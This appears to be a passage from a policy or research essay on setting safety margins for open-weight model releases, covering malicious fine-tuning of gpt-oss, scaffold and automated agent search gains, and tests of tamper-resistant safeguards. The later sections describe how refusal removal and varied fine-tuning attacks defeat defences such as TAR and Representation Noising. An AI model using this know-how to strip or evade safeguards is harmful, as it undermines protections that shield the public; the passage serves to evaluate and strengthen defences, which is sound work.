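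The tests are also small. TroubleshootingBench uses 52 questions to compare models with experts. If we treat those questions as a random sample, a model that gets half of them right has a 95% confidence interval of about 14 points either way. A finding of "no clear difference" on a test of that size doesn't rule out a real difference. When setting a safety margin, the developer should compare the upper end of the interval with the threshold, because the model might be that capable.

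Most of these tests are also harmless stand-ins for the real task. OpenAI's threshold concerns help to novices, and trials with people come closer to measuring that, but they are hard to do well. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 participants wrote a plan for a dangerous biological task using either a pre-launch version of the Beam model or Kimi K3, each under an alias. The trial involved no laboratory work, one result was an extreme outlier, and the difference was not statistically significant. The report concludes that neither model gives novices material help. I would draw a weaker conclusion, because a trial that small can easily miss a real effect.

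### Why the cyber training achieved so little

For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which a player proves success by finding a hidden string of text (the flag). OpenAI held back the professional-level challenges for the final test and blocked the model from websites with published solutions.

The training seemed to raise the professional score slightly, but the gain was within the margin of error. No version of gpt-oss did better than o3 on any of the cyber tests. OpenAI also used five cyber ranges, four easy and one of medium difficulty, which are simulated networks where an attacker has to chain several steps together. Every model scored 0% unless OpenAI gave it hints.

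Wallace and colleagues convincingly attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to the browser. Neither could help much in the cyber tests, because gpt-oss never refused there and the browser was nearly useless. The fine-tuned model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%.

Most of the model's failures had little to do with security. It wasted time on long-running commands, mishandled its tools, used hints poorly and abandoned promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on general agentic skills, so a short specialised run could do little more to fix these failures.

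That explanation also limits how far the result applies to other models. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a small Llama model trained for security work. Its RL stage alone added 5.8 and 9.7 points on two tests of threat-intelligence analysis and 10.2 points on a mathematics test. We can't compare these gains directly with OpenAI's, because analysing threats differs from breaking into a network. But a developer whose model has had little RL shouldn't assume that outsiders will gain as little as OpenAI did.

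### Repeated attempts

OpenAI also tried to raise the cyber scores by training gpt-oss on successful solutions from a precursor of o3, and by building a simple scaffold that sampled several possible next steps and had the model pick one. It reported that none of the extra methods gained more than four percentage points or would have brought gpt-oss up to o3's level.

An attacker can also just keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated how many attempts per challenge it would take before gpt-oss had solved 75% of the professional challenges at least once. They fitted the curve

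pass@*k* = 100 · (1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α)),

where pass@*k* is the percentage of challenges solved within *k* attempts, *p* is the chance of success on a single attempt, and α measures how much the attempts differ from each other. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If it is smaller, later attempts tend to repeat earlier mistakes, and *k* attempts are worth only *k*^α independent ones. The fit gave 367 attempts.

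This estimate is very uncertain because a modest error in α can change it by a factor of three. For example, if *p* were 5%, reaching 75% would take 27 independent attempts. That corresponds to about 240 real attempts if α is 0.6, and about 730 if α is 0.5.

The formula also assumes that the model will eventually solve every challenge. If more than a quarter of the challenges are beyond it, no number of attempts will get it to 75%. If someone finds a better way to vary the attempts, for example by showing the model what its last attempt got wrong, far fewer than 367 might be enough.

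Whether 367 attempts are a real obstacle depends on the attack. Wallace and colleagues think a well-resourced attacker could make that many when searching open-source code for vulnerabilities on its own machines, where nobody is watching. Someone attacking a live system would risk detection with each failure. The flag also makes it immediately clear which attempt worked, and real attacks don't always provide such a clear signal. A developer should therefore not make the same allowance for repeated attempts in every dangerous field.

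### From the scores to the threshold

OpenAI's argument about absolute danger depends on a comparison with o3. The company had judged o3 to be below High in both fields, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss was no better than o3 overall. If the judgement about o3 was right and the tests cover the abilities that matter, the fine-tuned gpt-oss was also below High.

But this gives no figure for the margin. METR describes o3 as close to the High threshold because it had beaten the expert baseline in three of four biology evaluations, all but ProtocolQA. OpenAI had already treated a later system, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. A model that roughly matches o3 on SecureBio's tests may therefore have had little margin left in biology. The margin in cybersecurity was probably larger, because OpenAI considered o3 well below High there and gpt-oss failed even the easy cyber ranges.

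METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for its High capability level. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share the numbers, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. Under its published framework, OpenAI decides holistically whether a model reaches High and also weighs other evidence. Without the numbers, nobody outside the company can calculate how far gpt-oss fell short, or check whether OpenAI changed the thresholds after seeing the results.

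The rest of METR's review was more favourable. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. It considers five of those six implemented and the sixth, about criteria, partly addressed. OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17, but the totals in METR's table add up to eight. At least one recommendation mattered a good deal to the result, because it led OpenAI to correct an early version of ProtocolQA that had overstated performance and to retest all the models.

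OpenAI limited METR's recommendations to those it could carry out within 14 business days, and the early results it shared with METR came from malicious fine-tuning of another model, o4-mini. METR also signed a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve its published account. METR says it removed one reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request and did not change its conclusions. The review is good evidence that competent outsiders examined the method and that OpenAI improved it. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or the merits of the release, so the review shouldn't be cited as an endorsement of either.

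In the original abstract of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues wrote that their results had "contributed to" the decision to release. In the abstract of the version that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, they wrote that the results had led them to believe the net new harm from the release was "limited". The later wording is a claim about marginal risk, which the study supports better than it supports any particular distance from the threshold.

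### One team's best effort at one date

Worst-case fine-tuning measures the best result one team could get with its methods, data and time, so despite the name, it gives only a lower bound on what others could do. That bound is still much better than the one from testing the released model, and it lets the developer start from a higher and more realistic score.

Wallace and colleagues say much the same about their own work. Their training data was fairly small and left out important skills. It had many cryptography puzzles but no real vulnerabilities unknown to the software's makers. They did not try further pre-training, the broad training on text that gives a model most of its knowledge. OpenAI had filtered some hazardous biology from gpt-oss's original data, and an attacker might try to put it back this way. They also used basic scaffolds, and they cite earlier work in which more elaborate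 scaffolds that track progress and hand tasks to sub-agents improved performance.

The scaffolds may be the most serious of these limits for cybersecurity, because a better scaffold might fix failures such as losing track of time, mishandling tools and giving up too soon. OpenAI's result is fairly strong evidence that a short cyber training run would not have made gpt-oss dangerous in 2025, but much weaker evidence about what the same weights could do with a better scaffold.

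The date of a measurement matters as well. In July 2026 the British and American government institutes for AI testing examined Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its planned open-weight release (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a long simulated attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models (TechInformed, *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*). The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access. Their range differed from OpenAI's, so the scores aren't comparable, but 0% on an easy range is no longer typical of open-weight models.

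A developer releasing a model like that can't rely on OpenAI's finding that cyber fine-tuning adds little. The model OpenAI tested was limited by general failings before it was limited by its knowledge of security. In a model with fewer of those failings, specialised training might help more, or it might again add little because the developer has already done most of it, so the developer has to run the test to find out. The gpt-oss weights also need retesting as training methods and data improve.

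## Allowing for later scaffolding and automated agent search

OpenAI tested gpt-oss only with basic scaffolds, and a developer also has to allow, before release, for better ones that don't exist yet. (Many researchers call a scaffold a harness.)

### What a scaffold adds to fixed weights

In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), a scaffold calls the model repeatedly, keeps track of what has happened, and chooses later queries based on earlier answers.

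Suppose someone asks a model to fix a bug in a large program. Tools let it open files and run the program's tests. A memory, which can be a plain file of notes, keeps its findings available when the record of its work grows too long to read at once. A planning step splits the job into parts. The scaffold can also request several fixes from the model, run the tests on each and keep one that passes, or have one copy of the model review another's work.

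The same paper suggests that scaffolds help by correcting errors and by letting the model handle problems too large for a single call. If so, they help most when a model has the necessary knowledge but loses its way, as gpt-oss did in OpenAI's cyber tests. A scaffold can't supply missing knowledge unless it includes a tool for finding it, such as a web browser.

### Measuring the gain in training compute

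An early attempt to put these gains on one scale came from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They converted each gain into a compute-equivalent gain (CEG). Suppose that a model trained with compute *C* scores *p* on a benchmark, and that a new technique raises its score to *p*\*. If a model without the technique would need training compute *C*′ to score *p*\*, then

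CEG = *C*′/*C*.

A CEG of 5 means that the technique improves performance on this benchmark as much as five times the training compute would. The table gives some of the estimates.

| Type | Technique | CEG | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Training a model to use a calculator, search engine and calendar | over 20 on facts, maths and dates | unchanged |
| Tools | Training a model to use a web browser | over 13 on a question-answering test | unchanged |
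| Prompting | Putting a few solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one benchmark, lower on others | 5 to 50 times |
| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that explores a tree of possible solutions | over 10 on short programming problems | about 80 times |
| Choosing answers | Having a trained checker pick the best of 100 | over 26 on a maths test | 200 times |
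| Choosing answers | Selecting among thousands of programs | about 6 on a coding test | under 2 times |
| Training data | Imitating a stronger model's explanations | about 10 | unchanged |
| Training data | Learning from human demonstrations and preferences | over 3,900 at following instructions, nothing on many language tests | unchanged |

Most of the techniques had a CEG above 5, and their one-time training cost was typically under 1% of the original training cost. The gain from a single technique could thus exceed the sixfold buffer that Google and Anthropic used at the time.

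These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and relied on published results, which tend to come from benchmarks where the technique does well. The 3,900 figure comes from the same measure that the training was meant to improve.

The CEG is often undefined for agents. A bare language model can't browse the web or run code no matter how much compute went into training it, so *C*′ may not exist. Davidson and colleagues suggested comparing one agent design with another instead, but found little data for this in 2023. They also suspected that combining techniques has diminishing returns, but lacked the data to test this.

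Researchers have since made many such comparisons. *Mingbird* (2026) cites one by Starace, who ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a test for general assistants, and found that changing the scaffold moved a model's score by up to 28 points. It also cites a study of 66 configurations in which the ranking of the models reversed from one scaffold to another.

### One model, two scaffolds, one day

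*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) reports an even larger difference. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize tested Astra in two scaffolds and published both sets of results on the same day.

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
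| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Standard scaffold, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so the model can build on earlier work. The best result with the adapter also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

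People can easily mistake the effect of a new scaffold for the effect of a new model. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard scaffold.

Astra is a closed model, and these puzzles with fixed rules don't test dangerous abilities. The adapter also uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, so the size of the gap may differ for other models. But someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can see all of its reasoning and keep as much of it as they like. Developers testing such a model should at least do the same, or limits in their software may lead them to underestimate what the weights can do.

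### How automated search works

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, set out the basic loop of automated agent search:

1. The archive starts with known designs, such as one in which several copies of a model debate the answer.
2. A searching model reads the archive, describes a new design and writes it as code. It reviews the design twice to make sure it is new.
3. The program tests the new scaffold on a set of validation tasks. If the code fails, the searching model gets up to five chances to repair it.
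4. The scaffold goes into the archive with its score, and the search returns to step 2.

This search keeps weak designs as well as good ones, because even weak designs can contain ideas that are useful in later ones. The best scaffold for one set of logic puzzles combined ideas from rounds 5, 11 and 12, none of which had immediately led to high scores.

GPT-4 did the searching, and the much weaker GPT-3.5 ran inside the scaffolds. After 30 rounds, Hu and colleagues compared the results with the best hand-designed scaffold on questions the search had not used. Scores were higher with the scaffolds found by the search, at 79.4 compared with 65.8 in reading comprehension and 53.4% compared with 39.0% in mathematics. In graduate-level science, the gain was only from 31.6% to 34.6%, which is about the size of the error bars. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 often lacked the knowledge for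 the science questions, whereas many of its errors in reading and mathematics were slips that a scaffold could catch.

Scaffolds found with GPT-3.5 also helped other models. On the logic puzzles, GPT-4 scored 37.0% with the best of three such scaffolds, up from 23.0% with its best hand-designed scaffold. By the same comparison, Claude Sonnet rose from 39.3% to 48.3%.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system in which the agent being improved also makes the improvements. It starts with one coding agent that has a command line and a simple file editor. In each round, the program picks an agent from an archive of those kept so far, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. A separate model reads the agent's failures and proposes a change, and the agent then rewrites its own code. The program tests the new agent and keeps it only if it can still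 edit code. About half of the new agents could.

After 80 rounds, the agents had better editing tools, made several attempts at each task and used a model to choose between them. The next table gives the scores on SWE-bench Verified, which uses real bugs in Python software, and on Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages.

| Test | Model in the scaffold | First agent | Best agent |
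|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The gain from transfer was large on SWE-bench but only about one point on Polyglot. The scaffolds also transferred unevenly between the tests. The scaffold from SWE-bench raised the Polyglot score from 14.2% to 28.9%, while the scaffold from Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%.

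A run on SWE-bench took two weeks and cost about $22,000, well within the budget of a professional team.

Anyone using these figures to set a margin should correct for how the scaffold was chosen. The search picks the scaffold that scored best on the search tasks, which exaggerates its quality. The score rose by 24 points on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, but by only 16.5 points on the full benchmark. There is no similar comparison for the SWE-bench scores.

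The starting scaffold was also very weak. According to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 52.8% in mini-SWE-agent, a hand-written scaffold of about 100 lines of Python. The comparison is loose because Zhang and colleagues used only part of the benchmark, but it suggests that a developer who tested with mini-SWE-agent would have missed about 7 points of ability rather than 40.

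Later systems search more freely or with more information. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that Hyperagents can edit the search procedure, which Zhang and colleagues had kept fixed. In *Meta-Harness* (2026), the searching agent can consult all the logs and scores from earlier rounds. Several earlier methods gave the agent 100 to 30,000 tokens (fragments of words) per step.

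### What searches have found for open-weight models

*StarHarness* (2026) reports the largest gains for open-weight models. It developed scaffolds for office and IT tasks with the closed model GPT-5.4, then ran other models in the unchanged scaffolds. The open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B rose from 25.6% to 70.0% on ITBench, a test of IT operations. Its successor, Qwen3.6-27B, rose from 18.2% to 38.8% on one business benchmark and from 48.2% to 75.5% on another.

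The search did not use the Qwen models, but the scores cover the full benchmarks, which may include tasks from the search. *HarnessCompass* (2026) gives an idea of how much this overlap can matter. A scaffold developed with GPT-5.4 raised another closed model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, by 8 points on the search tasks and by 3.4 on held-out tasks.

A stricter test of a model of the same size showed a much smaller gain. *Pistis Technical Report* (2026) describes a scaffold search for a fixed model with 27 billion parameters. The researchers selected the scaffold without using the test questions and ran the final test once, with the same limit on searches and page views for both scaffolds. Accuracy rose from 26.8% to 28.6%.

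Some models are too weak to benefit. *Harness-Zero* (2026) had one copy of a model review each step that another copy proposed, and compared this setup with a scaffold found by automated search. On the USPTO benchmark, the reviewer setup scored 4 points higher than the searched scaffold with the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but 12 points lower with the smaller Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The Qwen reviewer replaced two thirds of the steps it saw and made results worse overall. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) found that automated searches sometimes helped weaker models, but bad runs often gave no improvement or made performance worse.

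The gains range from about 2 points to more than 40, depending on the model, the task, the starting scaffold and how strictly the researchers kept the test separate, so a developer can't take one typical figure from this work. None of these searches targeted a dangerous ability.

### Do the gains level off?

Gains often level off within a single search. In *MemoHarness* (2026), the score on a financial-analysis benchmark rose from 42.5% to a peak of 65.0% around the eighth and ninth rounds. On a coding benchmark that the model could already nearly solve, the score stayed between 91.2% and 95.0%. When Zhang and colleagues kept the searching agent fixed, the gains tapered off quickly and the score reached 39%, compared with 50% when the agent could improve itself.

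Good scaffolds also make less difference to stronger models. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with mini-SWE-agent and 77.6% with the far more elaborate OpenHands. *Beyond the Model* (2026) found that the advantage of one elaborate scaffold over mini-SWE-agent shrank from about 6 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.67 with the stronger Qwen3.7-Max.

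This is weaker evidence of levelling off than it seems, because strong models have fewer tasks left to gain on these benchmarks. The comparison is also between models with different weights, whereas a margin concerns what the same weights can do over time. A model released below a dangerous threshold will, by design, still fail many of the relevant tasks, so it may be in the middle range, where a model can use a good scaffold and still needs one.

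*Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) tests more directly whether search gives a model new ability or only makes its existing ability more reliable. The researchers gave models up to 64 or 128 attempts at each task and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. On all three benchmarks, the scaffold found by search had a smaller average advantage over the original scaffold with the most attempts than with a single attempt. With many attempts, the model in the new scaffold did not beat a larger model in the original scaffold on two of the benchmarks, or the same model with more reasoning effort on the third.

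If that pattern holds more widely, a developer can roughly estimate how much later scaffolds might improve a model by giving it many attempts now. The estimate will be too low where a scaffold adds something that more attempts can't, such as a tool, or where a task has so many steps that even 128 attempts all fail. The pattern also means that the allowances for scaffolds and for repeated attempts (hundreds per challenge, in OpenAI's estimate for gpt-oss) overlap, so adding them would count some of the gain twice.

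Scaffolding gains may continue if the models that search for better scaffolds keep improving. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) kept the model inside the scaffold fixed and had five successive GPT releases search for improvements to the scaffold, each with the same budget. On OfficeQA, the gain rose with every release, from +0.03 to +0.49, and three of the four increases were larger than the test's noise. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) found that a cheaper searching model produced worse final scaffolds, even though its lower price allowed more rounds of search, because it was worse at diagnosing failures.

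Open-weight models can also search for better scaffolds. *Causal Improvement Graph for Agentic Harness Optimization* (2026) used GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro as searchers, and a new search method beat an older one with all three. Restricting access to closed models would therefore not stop these searches.

The two claims are compatible. A given searcher soon runs out of improvements, and a better one may then find more in the same weights. We can't tell from the *HarnessOpt-Bench* results whether the newer searchers raised the final limit or only got closer to it within the budget, since an older model with ten times the budget might have caught up. The results do show that when a search stops improving, it may have reached the limit of its searcher rather than the limit of the weights. I think each set of weights likely has a ceiling, given how quickly extra attempts close the gap,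 but none of these experiments measures it. A developer should therefore plan for further gains with each new generation of searchers.

### Gains that belong to another model

A stronger model can build the scaffold in advance or do some of the work each time the scaffold runs, and these two cases need different treatment.

*StarHarness* used GPT-5.4 to develop the scaffolds, but not during the runs with Qwen. Anyone with the finished scaffolds and the Qwen weights can get the same result without GPT-5.4. The whole gain should therefore count against the release, even though another company's model helped produce it. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) proposes a benchmark for this kind of help, in which strong models build scaffolds for a fixed, weaker one.

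If the scaffold calls the stronger model while it runs, testers can measure the released model's contribution by swapping models and comparing scores. Suppose, for illustration, that a scaffold solves 30% of the tasks with the released model in every role and 60% when a stronger closed model does the planning. If replacing the released model with an older open-weight model in that combination lowers the score to 52%, the released model adds 8 points to the combination, and it can reach 30% on its own.

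Swapping models also shows when performance depends largely on the scaffold. On ITBench, the four models in *StarHarness* started between 25.6% and 50.8%, and all finished between 70.0% and 79.4%. The scaffold may contain so much guidance about these tasks that the choice of model hardly matters, or the remaining tasks may be hard for all four models. Testing a much weaker model in the same scaffold would help show which explanation is right.

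### Setting the allowance

The allowance for scaffolding over a stated period of *T* years has three parts:

allowance = *s* + *h*(*T*) + *u*,

where *s* is the gain the developer measures before release, *h*(*T*) is the further gain it expects, and *u* covers error. All three have to be on the scale used for the margin, which in the earlier examples was factors of ten of effective compute.

The developer can put *s* on that scale by comparing agents with agents, as Davidson and colleagues suggest. It runs models of several sizes from one family in the same good public scaffold and records how the score rises with training compute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points and that the model up for release scores 35%. If the developer's own search raises that score to 44% on held-out tasks, the gain is 9 points and *s* is 9/15, or 0.6. A developer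 that compares the 44% with the threshold should leave *s* out, because the 44% already includes the gain from the search.

The search should use the strongest searcher available and start from the worst-case fine-tuned model. *CHART* (2026) found that the same search led to better scaffolds when the model had received more training. Gains from training and scaffolding can therefore reinforce each other, so a developer that measures them separately and adds them may underestimate the combined gain.

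The tasks also need to be strictly separated. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) is a good example. It uses different sets for searching, replication and the final test, and no passage or question appears in more than one of them. The researchers also fixed their plan before using any item from the replication or final test sets.

The developer can estimate *h*(*T*) by taking an open-weight model from a year ago, finding the best score that scaffolds gave it then, and running today's scaffolds and searchers on the same weights. If the score is now 4.5 points higher, the model gained 0.3 in a year. Over three years it would gain 0.9 if the gains continue steadily, and less if they level off. Repeating this with models of several ages would show whether the gains are steady or levelling off. The score after many attempts can serve as a check, because a forecast far above it needs a reason,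 such as a new tool.

The error term has several sources. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their Polyglot search three times, the results had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which would be 0.15 on this scale. A final test with about 270 tasks has a standard error of about 3 points, or 0.2. The largest source is probably the difference between the test tasks and the dangerous ones, given how widely the gains vary between benchmarks. Suppose the developer puts that at 0.4. If the errors are independent, they combine to

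√(0.15² + 0.2² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.47.

A cautious developer might double this, so that *u* is 0.94. The allowance is then 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.94, or about 2.4, and the model would have to be below the threshold by a factor of about 280 in effective compute. If the later gains level off at a total of 0.4, the factor falls to about 90.

More realistic tasks would help about as much. Halving the largest error, from 0.4 to 0.2, would cut the factor from 280 to about 140 even if the gains continued steadily. In cybersecurity, a developer can build realistic tasks fairly easily because a program can check whether an attack on a test network worked. That check also helps outsiders search for better scaffolds, so *h*(*T*) should probably be larger there than in biology.

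## Checking claims that safeguards survive fine-tuning

A developer could accept a smaller margin if outsiders could not remove its model's safeguards. OpenAI removed the refusals from gpt-oss with a little extra training, so it had to judge the release by what the model could do without them. Several research groups say they have built safeguards that survive such training. If they are right, part of a model's dangerous ability stays out of reach and need not count against the threshold. But a developer that relies on a safeguard outsiders can remove will overstate its margin by the amount of dangerous ability the safeguard was hiding.

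### A model that refuses and a model that can't

A model may fail to help with a dangerous task because it refuses, or because it lacks the knowledge or skill. Someone who holds the weights can remove refusals with little effort, but supplying missing knowledge takes much more.

A developer can't tell from a low test score whether a model is unable to do a task or has only been trained not to. Even unlearning, which aims to remove the ability, mostly left the knowledge recoverable when Che and colleagues tested it.

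Models with their refusals removed are now common. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a Financial Times report from May 2026, quotes the author of one removal tool as saying that people have made more than 3,500 models with it and that users have downloaded them 13 million times. According to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from the same month, the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists over 6,000 models stripped by one popular technique, up from about 600 in 2024. These counts show that people routinely republish stripped models, but the first two figures are the tool author's own, many of the models are probably near-copies of each other, and downloads don't measure how many people misuse them.

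### Two strategies and four templates

An attacker needs a model that will help with harm and is still capable enough to be useful, so a defence can try to prevent either one. Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen defences and sorted them by which they try to prevent. Twelve use what they call anchoring, which tries to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. The other three use what they call self-destruction, which lets the model learn harmful behaviour but tries to make that training ruin its general ability.

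Both strategies work through the loss, the number that training tries to lower. A loss is high when the model's predictions are far from the desired text. Write θ for all of the model's weights, and define four losses:

- *H*(θ) is the loss on harmful answers. When it is low, the model produces them well.
- *C*(θ) is the loss on ordinary tasks. When it is low, the model is capable.
- *S*(θ) is the loss on refusals. When it is low, the model refuses harmful requests.
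- *A*(θ) = *S*(θ) + *C*(θ) is the alignment loss. Every defence includes it, because a developer wants to release a model that is both safe and useful.

Zloczower and colleagues found that the fifteen defences reduce to four templates. In each one, the developer trains the model before release to make an expression as small as possible. Six defences use the first:

max over δ in Δ of *A*(θ + δ), plus λ*C*(θ).

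Here δ is a small change to the weights or to the model's internal activations, Δ is the set of changes that the developer considers, and λ sets how much ordinary ability counts. The developer looks for the change in Δ that does the most damage and trains the model to stay safe under it. After training, the model's refusals should survive small shifts in any direction.

The second template tries to remove what an attacker would build on:

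*A*(θ) − β*H*(θ) + α*R*(θ; *D*ₕ).

*D*ₕ is a set of harmful examples, *R* measures how much usable structure the model's activations still have on those examples, and α and β are weights. Because of the minus sign, training raises the harmful loss. Representation Noising, the 2024 method whose standard for a viable defence appeared earlier, uses a loss of this form, with an *R* that is small when the activations look like random noise.

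Five defences simulate an attack during training:

*A*(θ) + λ*P*(θ′), where θ′ = attack(θ; *D*ₕ).

The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples for one or more steps, producing weights θ′. *P* is a penalty on the copy's behaviour. The defence is a form of anchoring if *P* is large when the copy complies with harmful requests, and self-destruction if *P* is large when the copy still does ordinary tasks well.

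The fourth template ties the two kinds of ability together without simulating anything:

*A*(θ) + *Q*(θ; *D*ₕ, *D*ₒ).

*D*ₒ is a collection of ordinary examples, and *Q* is small when getting better at *D*ₕ would make the model worse at *D*ₒ. One of the two defences of this type, SEAM, does this by making the harmful and ordinary examples pull the weights in opposite directions. (The fifteenth defence combines the second and third templates.)

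Every template models a limited attacker. The first covers changes inside Δ, the second covers the features the model had when the developer trained it, and the third covers an attack of a certain length. The fourth relies on a coupling that training created, so more training can undo it. Nothing maintains these properties after release, so Zloczower and colleagues predicted that the protection would wear off as an attacker kept training. This prediction has to be tested, because the formulas alone don't rule out a region too wide for any affordable attack to leave.

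### What TAR claimed

The best-known defence that trains a model against simulated attacks is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues applied it to Llama 3 8B in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They first scrambled the model's internal representations of dangerous material, which lowered its scores but offered little protection by itself. They then trained the model for 750 rounds. In each round, they simulated fine-tuning attacks of 64 steps, measured how well the attacked copies did on dangerous text, and adjusted the original weights so that the copies would do worse. A second term in the training objective kept the model's behaviour on harmless text close to what it had been.

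Henderson and colleagues had used a penalty meant to make the attacker's loss as high as possible. Tamirisa and colleagues found that this disrupted only the first few steps of a simulated attack, after which the attack recovered. Instead, training the attacked copies to give evenly spread, uncertain predictions disrupted the attack from start to finish.

They then ran up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, of 500 steps by default, and tested the results on WMDP, where guessing scores 25%.

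| Field | No defence | TAR before attack | TAR after attack (average) | Best other defence after attack (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% |

No earlier method had come close to this result. TAR lowered the model's general knowledge score by 10.6 points on average. It was much less effective at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the defended model and 72.5% of the time against the ordinary one. Tamirisa and colleagues also reported that protection varied against fine-tuning methods that use less compute, such as LoRA.

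Low average scores don't rule out a successful attack, and an attacker needs only one. If five of the 26 biology attacks had brought the score back to 65% and the other 21 had left it at 28%, the average would be about 35%.

### Different seeds, different results

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-tested TAR and Representation Noising with the models that their developers had published. By their account, TAR's developers had at that time claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. (The current version of the TAR paper claims hundreds.)

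Qi and colleagues began by repeating three of the original attacks on TAR with the original code, varying only the random seed, which determines random choices such as the order of the training examples. The TAR paper had reported two of these attacks as complete failures and the third as a partial success, with a score of about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, and the best run of each scored above 60%, close to the undefended model's score. *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a master's thesis from MIT, also found that the same attack could succeed from some starting points and fail from others.

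Representation Noising had the same weakness, which the original test could not have revealed because its code always presented the training data in the same order. Once Qi and colleagues shuffled the data, the worst of five runs was almost as harmful as an attack on the undefended model at two of the three learning rates. (The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights.)

A single failed attack is weak evidence that a safeguard survives fine-tuning. If an attack works in three runs out of ten, a tester who runs it once will probably report that the safeguard held, while an attacker who runs it five times has an 83% chance of breaking it.

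Switching to a widely used training program or slightly changing the training schedule also made the attacks more reliable. Qi and colleagues traced the difference to the first few steps of the attack, where TAR caused enormous updates that broke the model. The defence may have depended on the attacker's training run failing in this way, and a steadier run got past it.

The safeguard in one public version of TAR failed even without an attack. The model scored about 25% on the biology questions in the standard test format, but over 45% when Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in its usual chat format and read its full answers. A later version fixed this but became overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

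A useful test of whether a model has lost a dangerous ability or just doesn't show it is to fine-tune the model on data without the dangerous material. If the ability comes back, the knowledge was still in the weights. A model protected by TAR largely recovered its biology score after training on text that the defence was designed to leave alone. With Representation Noising, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples restored much of the harmful behaviour.

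Qi and colleagues ask developers to make narrower claims about such defences, but don't conclude that the defences are worthless. They compare these narrower claims to the ratings for household safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover longer attacks or other tools.

### Training for longer

Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens when fine-tuning continues past fifteen minutes. They applied six of the fifteen defences, covering both strategies and every template except the second, to Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Zephyr 7B. They then fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs at three learning rates, for 72 runs in total. Each run made three passes through the pairs, or 3,375 steps. They fine-tuned the undefended models in the same way.

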